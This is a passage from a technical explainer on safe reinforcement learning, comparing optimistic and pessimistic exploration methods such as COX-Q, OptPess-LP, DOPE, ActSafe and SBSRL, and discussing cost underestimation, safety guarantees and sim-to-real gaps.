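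Small errors in the critics' estimates matter because the cost limit is also small. The critics predict discounted cost, so Li and colleagues convert the episode limit to a discounted limit. In their navigation tasks, a limit of 10 over 400 steps becomes 1.0 with a discount factor of 0.975, so an error of 0.2 is a fifth of the limit. The conversion also assumes that costs accumulate evenly over the episode, although collisions tend to come in bursts.

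COX-Q also has a rule that does not depend on the critics. It compares recently recorded costs with the limit and shortens the maximum step when they are too high. This corrects for persistent errors, but only after the agent has incurred the costs.

The rules worked well for simulated robots that incur a cost when they move too fast. Over ten training runs per robot, COX-Q kept its data-collection cost close to or below the cost limit, especially after the early phase, and its test cost soon fell almost to zero. (The paper gives the cost limit as 5 in one place and 25 in another.) On one of the four robots, the humanoid, none of the competing agents learned to walk fast enough to reach the speed limit, so their near-zero costs there are weak evidence of safety.

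Li and colleagues also trained versions of COX-Q with some components removed. On the speed tasks, ORAC-style exploration and COX-Q's exploration both raised the data-collection cost above that of an agent with no optimistic shift, but COX-Q kept the increase within the limit. The higher return came mostly from the critics. COX-Q pools the quantiles predicted by five critics and, on the speed tasks, discards the lowest cost predictions and the highest reward predictions. The version with these critics but no optimistic exploration already achieved a higher return than the competing algorithms.

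In the navigation tasks, the exploration rule hardly mattered. Obstacles are sparse, so reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% in one task. But the critics underestimated the cost early in training, and the agents exceeded the cost limit both while collecting data and in tests. Li and colleagues conclude that for tasks with rare costs, this underestimation is the main problem, more than how the agent explores.

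### Why critics underestimate cost

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trace the underestimation of cost to the way a policy uses its critic. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 4 in three cases out of four. A policy that picks the action with the lower estimate therefore acts on an average estimate of 4.5. The critic then uses the lower estimate to update its prediction for the previous state, and the error spreads backwards through the episode.

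Gao and colleagues compared critics' predictions with the average cost of 1,000 simulated episodes for two well-known on-policy algorithms. The predictions were consistently too low during training, so underestimation is not only a problem of off-policy learning. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which deals with learning from a fixed set of recorded data, notes that data collected by other policies can also lead to underestimates. Its method uses the high end of several critics' estimates to judge whether a policy is safe, even though this rules out some acceptable policies.

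An incorrect assumption about the shape of the cost distribution can have the same effect. One version of WCSAC, which *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reimplemented, treats future cost as a bell curve. It estimates the average of the worst tenth by adding about 1.75 standard deviations to the mean. For the short path in the maze, with the guard present in 10% of episodes, this formula gives about 13, whereas the worst tenth of episodes actually cost 20. In tests on four simulated robots, with a limit of 25 on the worst tenth of episodes and three training runs each, this version met the limit in every run for only two of the robots. (It used a fixed penalty weight, so it is not an exact replication of WCSAC.)

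The error also weakens the mechanisms that should control it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that an early underestimate in WCSAC leaves the penalty too weak. In COX-Q, an underestimate can make an unsafe state count as safe, so that the agent follows the reward alone. It also makes the permitted step too long. Both rules fail together because they rely on the same critics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that without accurate cost estimates, which the rules assume, the data-collection cost "is not effectively controlled", especially early in training.

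Disagreement among critics is not a reliable warning either. Critics that learn from the same data can all be wrong in the same direction, and then they disagree little. In OAC, the two critics even learn from the same target value. Li and colleagues name this unreliability as the major limitation of COX-Q. Pooling the quantiles stabilizes learning, but it may also make the critics too similar in unfamiliar states, where an uncertainty estimate is most useful.

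The argument for optimism about cost is that the agent corrects an underestimate once it tries the action. If it overestimates the cost, it avoids the action and the error can last indefinitely, as seems to have happened with WCSAC in the maze. In COX-Q's navigation tasks, the critics' error did shrink towards zero as training went on. But each correction involves real violations, and choosing the lowest estimate keeps producing new errors.

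Gao and colleagues propose raising the cost estimate only where there is evidence of danger. Their algorithm stores unsafe states it has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It adjusts this extra cost by comparing the critic's predictions with the costs the agent actually incurred. In their simulated tasks, the bias fell close to zero and violations became much rarer. Adding the same constant everywhere worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Their convergence proof assumes a finite problem, a table with an entry for every state and action, and unlimited visits to each, and none of these conditions holds for a neural network that controls a robot.

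### The driving tests

Li and colleagues also tested COX-Q in the driving experiment where an optimistic agent had far more training accidents than a conservative one. The optimistic agent explored in the style of ORAC, and the conservative one was CAL. In SMARTS, a traffic simulator, the car had to overtake on a highway or turn left at an intersection or a T-junction. The ORAC-style agent used the same kind of critics as COX-Q, so the comparison between them is mostly about exploration. Each trained agent drove 2,000 test episodes per scenario. "Unsafe events" are collisions and departures from the road.

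| Scenario | Measurement | CAL | ORAC-style | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Collisions in tests | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Timeouts in tests | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in data collection | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Collisions in tests | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Timeouts in tests | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in data collection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Collisions in tests | 36 | 28 | 21 |
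| | Timeouts in tests | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Unsafe events in data collection | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

In all three scenarios, COX-Q had between a third and about half as many unsafe events during data collection as ORAC-style exploration. This is the clearest evidence in its favor. But CAL, which doesn't explore optimistically, had even fewer in every scenario. Restricting the optimism removed most of the unsafe events that optimism had added.

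The test results separate the two optimistic agents less clearly. Two equally safe agents could easily produce differences such as 12 against 18 or 21 against 28 collisions in 2,000 episodes by chance. Each agent was also trained only once, so nobody knows how much a second training run would change the figures.

For overtaking, the equal collision counts are misleading. The ORAC-style car ran out of time in 887 episodes (44%), so it avoided many collisions by never completing the maneuver. In the episodes that did not time out, it collided about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for COX-Q. Oddly, the agent with the least restricted exploration learned the most hesitant driving. Li and colleagues suggest that choosing directions that improve reward and cost together prevents excessive caution, but the hesitation could also be due to chance, since there was only one training run.

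None of these agents met the constraint. A crash costs 10 and the limit was 0.01 per episode, which allows two crashes in a test of 2,000 episodes. Counting both crashes and departures from the road, COX-Q had 103 unsafe events when overtaking, 14 at the intersection and 21 at the T-junction, or roughly 50, 7 and 10 times the limit. Li and colleagues were comparing ways of exploring under pressure, and they deliberately chose a nearly zero limit to keep the agent above it during training and so provoke conflicts between reward and cost. They also switched off the rule that shortens the maximum step when recent costs are high, because it would have stopped the optimistic exploration.

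Some of the crashes may have been hard to avoid, since other cars in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signaling. In trials where the cost function penalized leaving the road less than a collision, the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding other vehicles, so the final version penalizes both equally.

### Replications and later work

The ORAC-style driver comes closest to an independent test of ORAC, but it is not a replication. ORAC's code was not available, so Li and colleagues wrote their own implementation, which they used with the recommended settings for the navigation tasks. They could not find settings that made the original version work reliably on the speed and driving tasks, so they rebuilt it with their own critics for those. No independent replication of COX-Q seems to have appeared.

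Other work from 2026 focuses on estimating and constraining cost. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* trains several critics with a method meant to make their estimates more robust. Moghimi and Ávila Pires constrain only the cost above the limit. They report higher returns than every algorithm they compared their method with in sixteen navigation tasks, and equal or higher returns in six speed tasks. Together with COX-Q's navigation results, this suggests that better cost estimates and a better-chosen constraint currently help more than a better exploration rule.

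### What a frozen policy keeps

Under frozen deployment, the optimistic shift disappears because it belongs to the exploration policy, and the engineer installs the target policy. Ciosek and colleagues evaluate the target policy using only its mean, without random sampling. A policy that passes its tests on its mean actions may behave differently if it samples actions in use. To satisfy the second premise, that the measured policy is the deployed one, the engineer therefore has to install the tested version with the same treatment of randomness.

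Optimism still affects the frozen policy through the data. As Ciosek and colleagues note, the upper bound can influence the critics only by changing which states and actions end up in the memory. How much of this effect remains at the end of training depends on the size of the memory and how quickly the shift shrinks. ORAC's robots trained for 5 million steps with a memory of 1 million. If the memory discards its oldest entries first, as is usual, it ended up holding only data from the last fifth of training, when the shift had fallen from 4 to below 0.8. The most optimistic early exploration then affected the final policy only through what the networks had already learned from it. In the driving tests, the memory was large enough to hold all 512,000 training steps.

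These data could make the frozen policy safer, because the critics are trained on more dangerous situations, or less safe, because the critics are trained on fewer of the situations the target policy gets into. Neither effect is clear in the simulators. ORAC-style exploration caused two to five times as many unsafe events in training as CAL did, but it did not lead to more collisions in tests. In the navigation tasks, all three versions of COX-Q performed about equally.

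The third premise, a correct cost estimate, also matters less for a frozen policy, because a test counts the costs that occur in the simulator and doesn't use the critic. If the critic underestimated costs during training and the policy is too risky as a result, enough test episodes will show it, and the engineer can reject the policy. An agent that keeps learning during deployment has no such check between the estimate and the action. At each step, the critics' current estimates determine how far it departs from its target policy, and an underestimate shows up as a violation on the real system.

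## Algorithms that are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost

ORAC and COX-Q use the low end of the cost range to guide exploration. Other algorithms are also optimistic about reward but use the high end of the cost range. Several have a proof that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs from the first episode on stays within the limit. The proofs assume conditions that are hard to meet with neural networks and physical machines, and the agents can be very slow to learn.

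### Possibly the best, among the surely safe

Before each episode, the agent works out a range of plausible values for the return and the cost of each policy. It then solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r^{\mathrm{UB}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c^{\mathrm{UB}}(\pi) \le d,$$

where UB marks the upper end of a range. The agent discards every policy that might exceed the limit, and among the rest it runs the one that might earn the most. The new data narrow the ranges, and more policies become available.

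An algorithm that is optimistic about both quantities uses the lower end, $J_c^{\mathrm{LB}}$, in the constraint instead. Simão and colleagues show the effect in a two-step problem. In the first step, the agent moves to a risky state with probability $p = 0.9$. There, one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while the other has no reward or cost. If expected cost is limited to 0.1, the agent may take the costly action with probability at most $0.1/0.9$, or about 11%.

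Suppose the agent's estimate of $p$, 0.9, is exactly right, but its data are also compatible with any value from 0.6 to 1. An optimistic agent assumes 0.6, because it would then reach the risky state less often, and takes the costly action there with probability $0.1/0.6$, or 17%. Its true expected cost is $0.9 \times 0.17 = 0.15$, which is 50% above the limit. A pessimistic agent assumes 1 and takes the costly action 10% of the time, which gives up a little reward but keeps its expected cost at 0.09.

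### How many trials it takes

Hoeffding's inequality is a standard way to compute such a range. If an action's cost always lies between 0 and 1 and the trials are independent, then with 95% confidence the true average after $n$ trials is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the observed average. Take an action with an observed average cost of 0.08 and a limit of 0.10. After 100 trials the margin of error is 0.136, so the pessimistic estimate is about 0.22 and the agent may not adopt the action. After 10,000 trials the margin is 0.014, the estimate is about 0.094, and it may. The estimate first drops to the limit after about 4,600 trials. (An optimistic agent would have allowed the action from the start.)

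The agent can collect those trials because the limit applies to the average cost. It can mix the uncertain action with a baseline policy of known cost, in proportions that satisfy the limit even if the action's cost is as high as the pessimistic estimate. The table gives the largest share of decisions in which the agent may choose the uncertain action.

| Trials so far | Pessimistic estimate | Largest share, baseline cost 0.02 | Largest share, baseline cost 0.09 |
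|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.216 | 41% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.123 | 78% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.094 | 100% | 100% |

The gap between the cost limit and the baseline's cost determines how much the agent can experiment. If the agent keeps experimenting at its starting rate, the first 100 trials take about 1,200 decisions with the lower-cost baseline and 9,100 with the other.

An agent can stay within its budget and still cause real harm. The agent in the first row takes an untested action in 8% of its decisions. If a cost of 1 stands for a collision, every one of those actions might end in a crash, even though the expected cost meets the limit. All the guarantees below limit expected cost, so an agent with "zero violation" could still take the short path past the guard in the maze.

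### A proof of zero violation

Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave the first general proofs for this approach in 2021, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. They consider problems with a finite number of states $S$ and actions $A$, episodes of $H$ steps, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The agent does not know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities.

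They measure the price of learning by *regret*, the total expected return the agent gives up over $K$ episodes because it doesn't yet know the best safe policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k)\bigr),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$.

The first algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a baseline policy with a known expected cost $d_0$ strictly below the limit. An appendix relaxes the requirement that $d_0$ be known. For each state and action, the algorithm adds a penalty to the estimated cost and a bonus to the estimated reward, both of which shrink with the square root of the number of visits. The agent runs the baseline while the baseline's pessimistic cost is more than halfway from $d_0$ to the limit. After that, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

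Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in every episode meets the limit and the regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3}{d-d_0}\sqrt{S^3 A K}\right).$$

The designer chooses $\delta$. The symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms, and the formula omits a term that matters less as $K$ grows. The total loss grows with the square root of $K$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Running a hundred times as many episodes cuts this average to a tenth.

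The margin $d - d_0$ is in the denominator because of the mixing in the table. The best safe policy usually spends the whole cost limit, so its pessimistic cost exceeds the limit by some amount $u$ until the agent has no uncertainty left. Until then, the agent can match it only in part, by a mixture with the baseline. If the baseline's cost is known exactly, the largest share the best policy can have in the mixture is

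$$\frac{d-d_0}{d-d_0+u}.$$

The agent gives up the remaining share, which is roughly $u/(d-d_0)$ once $u$ is small. Because $u$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, the losses over $K$ episodes add up to an amount proportional to $\sqrt{K}/(d-d_0)$. Halving the baseline's margin $d-d_0$ therefore doubles the bound.

A small margin also prolongs the opening phase, in which the agent only runs the baseline. This phase lasts until the uncertainty falls below a fraction of the margin, and halving a small margin quadruples the number of episodes needed.

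OptPess-LP counteracts its pessimism about cost by making the reward bonus $1 + 4H/(d-d_0)$ times the cost penalty. With ten steps per episode ($H = 10$) and a margin $d-d_0$ of 1, the bonus is 41 times the penalty. Without such a bonus, the penalty would keep the agent away from everything it hasn't tried.

### When nobody knows a safe policy

The second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, applies when a strictly safe policy exists and the agent knows that policy's cost but not the policy itself. It adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, much like the deep learning methods. Its cost estimate is optimistic, and the pessimism comes from a buffer that the algorithm adds to the total cost and reduces from episode to episode. The regret has the same leading term as before, and the total violation stays below a bound that doesn't depend on the number of episodes.

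That is a much weaker promise than zero violation. Liu and colleagues define the total as

$$\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr)\Bigr)_+ ,$$

so cautious episodes offset dangerous ones. An episode whose policy is 3 over the limit and three episodes that are 1 under it add up to no violation at all. Simão and colleagues, by contrast, set each episode's violation to zero if it is negative and only then add them up, which rules out this kind of offsetting.

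The bound can also be very large. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode, a margin of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the published formula implies that the buffer takes about 80 billion episodes to shrink to half the margin. The bound on the violation grows in proportion to that number. Worst-case constants are usually too large, and the algorithm may do far better in practice, but Liu and colleagues ran no experiments to test this.

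### Knowing the dangerous part in advance

In AlwaysSafe, the algorithm of Simão and colleagues, the designer supplies an exact model of everything that affects the cost, and the agent learns the rest. For a robot arm that overheats, the model might track how often the motor has run in the last hour. For a household robot, it might mark the stairs on the map. The household robot's destination affects only the reward, so the agent can learn it.

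The agent can always use this model to compute an abstract policy, which considers only the features relevant to safety. Simão and colleagues prove that this policy stays within the cost limit however little the agent knows about everything else. It may collect less reward than the best policy because it ignores features that matter for reward. The agent therefore also computes a full policy with optimistic estimates and tests it by searching all transition models compatible with the data for the one under which that policy has the highest cost. If even this cost is within the limit, the agent runs the full policy. Otherwise, it runs the abstract one. A refined version of the algorithm tightens the limit step by step until the full policy passes.

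With probability $1-\delta$, neither version ever violates the limit. Simão and colleagues prove nothing about regret, but they conjecture a regret bound for the full policy, which is untested.

Simão and colleagues tested the algorithm on three small simulated problems, with 100 runs each. No version of AlwaysSafe exceeded the limit in any of them, while OptCMDP, which is optimistic about both reward and cost, did. On a grid with a cliff, OptCMDP violated the constraint for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe also lost less reward there, since keeping away from the edge improved both safety and reward. In the two problems where the full and abstract policies differ, only the refined version reached the best safe return. The simpler test always rejected the full policy, because a policy with an expected cost close to the limit fails that test if there is any uncertainty. The results are weaker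 support for the theorem because the experiments used narrower ranges than the theory prescribes, to cope with the size of the rewards in the cliff problem.

### Two kinds of optimism at once

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it stuck to its baseline policy for very long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), keeps the reward bonus and adds a second source of optimism by letting the agent assume the most favorable transition probabilities that its data allow.

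Favorable transitions made the optimistic agent in the two-step example unsafe. DOPE compensates for this risk by adding a penalty to the cost that is large enough to cover the difference between the favorable model and the true one. A policy that meets the cost limit with the penalty under the favorable model therefore also meets it in the true environment. Like OptPess-LP, DOPE needs a strictly safe baseline policy with a known cost, which it runs for a fixed number of episodes at the start.

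Every policy is then safe with probability at least $1-5\delta$, and the regret is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{S H^3}{d-d_0}\sqrt{A K}\right),$$

which is smaller than the bound for OptPess-LP by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. The opening phase becomes shorter too. For the toy problem with ten states, the bounds on its length are about 20 million episodes for OptPess-LP and 2 million for DOPE, leaving out constants and logarithms.

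These numbers are large partly because the ranges have to hold for all states, actions, steps and episodes at once. For the toy problem with a million episodes, DOPE's formula gives a margin of error of 0.069 after 10,000 visits, five times the margin in the single-action calculation above. The action with an average cost of 0.08 would need about 120,000 visits, even without allowing for uncertain transitions.

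Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on small simulated problems, with 20 runs each. In one, a wireless station sends media to a device over a fast connection, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9 per step, or a slow one, which does so with probability 0.1. The agent should keep the device's buffer from running empty but use the fast connection in at most five of ten steps on average. The baseline used only a fifth of this allowance. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit, while OptCMDP exceeded it substantially. DOPE's regret began to level off during the experiment, whereas OptPess-LP's was still growing at a constant rate at the end. DOPE had lower regret with baselines closer to the limit, although the bound suggests that a smaller margin should increase regret. A cautious baseline leaves more room for experiments, but it also collects less reward while the agent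 is running it.

| Algorithm | Must be known in advance | Proven violation | Proven regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | No safe policy | Grows with $\sqrt{K}$ | Grows with $\sqrt{K}$ |
| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy and its cost | None | Grows with $\sqrt{K}$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some strictly safe policy | Net total stays bounded | Grows with $\sqrt{K}$ |
| AlwaysSafe | An exact model of what affects cost | None | No proof |
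| DOPE | A strictly safe policy and its cost | None | Grows with $\sqrt{K}$, smaller factor |

All the entries hold with high probability.

### Continuous systems

A car has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so an agent cannot count visits to each and must generalize from the states it has seen. The guarantee then depends on how the agent generalizes.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state for any state and action and gives a margin of error, which is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. The model is *calibrated* if, with high probability, the true system lies within these margins everywhere and at all times. A policy counts as safe in *ActSafe* if it meets the limit under every system within the margins, or if it is similar enough to a policy that does.

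ActSafe is optimistic about information first and about reward later. In the first phase, the agent ignores the reward and runs whichever safe policy might take it through the states where its model is most uncertain. An agent that only pursued reward might get stuck, because reaching the best policy can require running low-reward policies to learn that similar ones are safe. Once the set of policies known to be safe is large enough, the agent starts optimizing for reward.

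The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, ActSafe meets the limit on expected cost in every episode. After a finite first phase, it also finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one it could have reached through safe steps. ActSafe cannot reach a better policy that unsafe ones separate from the starting point. The bound on the length of the first phase contains the factor $T^6/\epsilon^2$ for episodes of $T$ steps, so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

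Nobody can run this algorithm exactly, because it would have to check infinitely many policies against infinitely many systems. Even in the experiments with Gaussian processes, the agent tried out sequences of actions on a sample of predicted trajectories, took the worst cost among them and subtracted a large penalty if that cost exceeded the limit. With this approximation, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of learning to control a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart. The same agent without pessimism reached a higher reward but did incur costs.

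With neural networks, little of the theorem's machinery remains. To steer simulated robots from camera images, ActSafe used a policy with 750,000 parameters and made these replacements:

- An ensemble of neural networks took the place of the Gaussian process, and their disagreement took the place of the calibrated margin.
- The search for the worst plausible system became an extra charge on the cost, proportional to the disagreement. The factor of proportionality was a setting that the researchers chose, although the theory would require a particular size.
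- The optimizer guarantees that each update respects the constraint only if its estimates are right on average, and the researchers could not ensure this.
- Instead of starting from a safe policy, the agent collected data for 200,000 steps, or 200 full episodes, with no penalty for unsafe behavior.

With the usual Safety-Gymnasium limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than three competing algorithms after the warm-up, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In a set of harder tasks with sparse rewards, it broke the limit only once. However, these results were measured in a simulator, and the theorem's probability of $1-\delta$ doesn't apply to them.

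### Checking a sample of possible systems

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with ActSafe, brings the algorithm in the proof closer to one a computer can run. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number $M$ of possible systems from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened limit in each. If $M$ is large enough, at least one sampled system is very probably close to the real one, and the tightening covers the remaining difference.

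SBSRL maximizes the reward that its average model predicts, rather than an optimistic estimate, and requires the policy to pass through enough regions where the model is uncertain. If the most rewarding policy already does this, the requirement changes nothing. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, the agent has learned enough and stops exploring. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy used during learning is safe and the final one is close to the best policy reachable through safe changes.

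The number of samples is the weak point. The proof requires

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\bigl(1-e^{-n_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\bigr)},$$

where $n_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ a bound on how far the real system departs from the initial model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ a number that grows as the required closeness $\zeta$ gets stricter. For $\delta = 0.05$, $B = 2$ and $\phi = 3$, three state variables call for about 10 million sampled systems and six for about 32 trillion. The closeness requirement is strict as well. In an episode of 100 steps with costs of up to 1, a noise level of 0.1, three state variables and a margin of 1, the sampled system may differ from the real one by no more than about six millionths. Vignola and colleagues call their number a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice. An agent that uses far fewer no longer has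 the guarantee.

In simulation, SBSRL stayed within its limit in every episode on the pendulum and the cart, over five training runs each. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model violated it on both tasks.

The team also tested SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car, a rare case of an agent learning while deployed on hardware. The car had to drive around a stack of tires, with 60 control decisions per second, and the cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions. The agent first learned from recorded drives of the real car and then continued learning on the track. In three runs, it improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout, while a version that used only the average cost estimate incurred higher costs. The experiment shows that the idea can work on a physical machine, but the theorem doesn't cover this version because it also used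 an ensemble of neural networks, and three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantee requires calibrated uncertainty, which means that the true costs and dynamics must lie within the agent's ranges. In small finite problems, this can be proved mathematically if the agent observes the full state. With a Gaussian process, it depends on the model's assumed smoothness and on the bound $B$, both of which somebody has to supply. Comparing predictions with fresh data can reveal that the ranges are too narrow. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are wide enough, because the data come from where the agent has been, while the guarantee is needed for where it might go next. If the ranges are too narrow, the agent accepts policies too early. With ranges half the proper width, the action in the Hoeffding example would pass after about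 1,150 trials instead of 4,600, and an action that is really over the limit would pass more often. Disagreement within an ensemble is no more reliable as a warning here than disagreement among critics.

*Regular dynamics.* ActSafe requires that a small change in the action leads to a proportionally small change in the next state, and its proof uses the factor of proportionality. Both continuous methods also assume that random disturbances follow a normal distribution. Contact between objects breaks such assumptions. For example, a car that just misses a tire and keeps its speed would have hit the tire and stopped if it had turned a fraction of a degree less. Data can show that a system reacts more sharply than assumed, but only physical knowledge can establish that it never does. If the assumption fails, a policy very similar to a safe one may be dangerous, and the agent will treat it as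 safe. Finite problems don't need the smoothness assumption, but the agent has to learn about every state separately.

The assumption of a safe starting policy is the easiest to check, at least where a controller has been running for years and its costs have been recorded. As with any policy, confirming that a baseline close to the limit is safe takes many episodes. If the baseline is unsafe, violations begin in the first episode and may last for the whole opening phase. Misjudging the exact size of a safe baseline's margin is less serious. In OptPess-LP, later policies must still pass the pessimistic test, so the error mainly affects the reward. For SBSRL, a good record is not enough, because the starting policy must be safe in every system that the initial model and $B$ allow.

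All these algorithms assume that the environment doesn't change, because they pool data from every episode as though the same system had produced them. Liu and colleagues allow the rules to differ between steps, so a house may respond differently at noon and at midnight, but every episode must follow the same pattern. Wear, new residents and a hard winter all change that pattern. Suppose the action with an average cost of 0.08 has 10,000 trials behind it when a fault raises its true cost to 0.15. After 1,000 more trials, the pooled average is only 0.086 and the pessimistic estimate is 0.099, so the agent still counts the action as safe. The estimate crosses the limit only after more than 1,100 trials at the higher cost. Engineers can detect such a change by comparing recent data with old data, but only after it has begun to do damage.

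ActSafe tests one such change. The agent explored a simulated task for 300,000 steps, and then the researchers altered the robot's motors and the friction of the floor. The agent adapted without breaking its limit when it used pessimism and the cautious optimizer, but did not always do so without them. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the size of the change, and the theorem doesn't cover a system that changes.

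### Which system the guarantee covers

In each of these proofs, the agent's data come from the system the guarantee covers. If the data come from a simulator instead, the ranges converge to the simulator's costs. Ten million simulated trials of an action that costs 0.08 in the simulator produce a pessimistic estimate of about 0.0804. If the same action costs 0.12 on the real machine, the estimate is off by about a hundred times the stated margin, and more simulation only narrows the range around 0.08.

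The theorems are also least useful in a simulator, because their distinctive contribution is a guarantee of safety during learning. The final policy has a guarantee too, but ordinary test episodes would provide similar evidence about it with little effort.

SBSRL is a partial exception, since it can take a simulator as its initial model and guarantee safety on the real system. The bound $B$ then represents the difference between the two. But the theorem assumes $B$ is known, and simulated data cannot provide it. It has to come from measurements of the real system or knowledge of its physics.

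## Why a policy that is safe in a simulator can be unsafe on the real system

A test in a simulator supports a claim about the real system only if the simulator and the system behave alike, which was the fourth premise. No simulator matches reality exactly, so we need to know which differences raise the cost and by how much. A *distribution shift* is a change between training and deployment in the situations a policy meets or in the effects of its actions. The sim-to-real gap can cause several kinds of shift, and a policy may cope with one kind but fail under another.

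### Where simulator and reality differ

The real system's dynamics may differ from the simulator's, so the same action in the same state leads to a different result. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, trained policies in one simulator and ran them in an altered copy that stood in for the real system. In one task, a simulated running robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it moves faster than 3.21 meters per second. In the altered copy, the robot's motors are 10 to 30% stronger and its body is up to 10% lighter. A robot that has learned to run just under the speed limit may exceed it there with the same commands.

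The real system may also start in a different state from the simulated one. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) trained a policy to fly a simulated drone to a target without crossing a boundary. Every test flight began with the drone level and not rotating. If someone launches a real drone by hand in a gust, it may start tilted and drift sideways before it levels out. If it starts close to the boundary, that drift can carry it across.

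A policy may also receive worse information than in training, or its actions may take effect later. In *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), trained policies drive a real remote-controlled car. Motion-capture cameras measure the car's position, and a smoothing filter estimates its speed. The estimate lags behind the true speed, so it is too low while the car speeds up, and a policy trained with exact speeds would brake too late. Delayed actions have a similar effect. Tangri and Calliess's altered copy of a navigation task carries out each action one step late, so a robot that turns away from a hazard at the last moment ends up inside it.

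Other people and vehicles may not behave like their simulated versions. In SMARTS, the traffic simulator from the COX-Q experiments, other cars change lanes instantly and without signaling. Real drivers mostly signal and take a few seconds to move over, so a policy trained in SMARTS may be needlessly cautious around them. A policy could also be too bold if, for example, simulated drivers always braked when the agent's car pulled out, because it would learn that pulling out is safe.

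Finally, some events never happen in the simulator. For example, As and colleagues also trained policies for a four-legged robot on simulated flat ground, with no steps to climb or cables to trip over. More training there would not prepare the robot for a cable, and the simulated cost cannot account for a fall caused by one.

As Tangri and Calliess point out, a mismatch threatens the constraint only where the simulator underestimates the real cost. But training tends to lead the policy to such places, because it selects policies with a low simulated cost, and that cost may be low because the simulator is wrong. Optimistic exploration might strengthen or weaken this tendency. In addition, when accepting more cost brings more reward, the best policy in the simulator reaches the cost limit and leaves no margin for error.

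### How much a small mismatch can cost

Let $\tilde J_c(\pi)$ be a policy's expected discounted cost in the simulator and $J_c(\pi)$ its cost on the real system. Tangri and Calliess use a standard result to bound the difference:

$$\bigl|J_c(\pi)-\tilde J_c(\pi)\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost per step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for cost. The mismatches in starting states and transitions, $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_T$, are *total variation distances*, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Roughly, $\varepsilon_T = 0.001$ means that the real system sends the agent to a different next state than the simulator would about once in 1,000 steps. $\varepsilon_T$ is averaged over the states and actions that the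 policy visits in the simulator, so it depends on the policy.

The bound assumes that both systems have the same states, actions and costs, but it can still cover most of the shifts above. Other drivers' behavior is part of the transitions, and the bound can account for a delay if the state includes the most recent actions. An event that is missing from the simulator and occurs once in 1,000 steps on the real system contributes 0.001 to $\varepsilon_T$.

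With $c_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon_0=0$ and $\varepsilon_T=0.001$, the bound is

$$100 \times (0.99 \times 0.001 \times 100) = 9.9.$$

A policy with zero cost in the simulator could therefore have a cost of 9.9 on the real system, nearly all that a cost limit of 10 allows.

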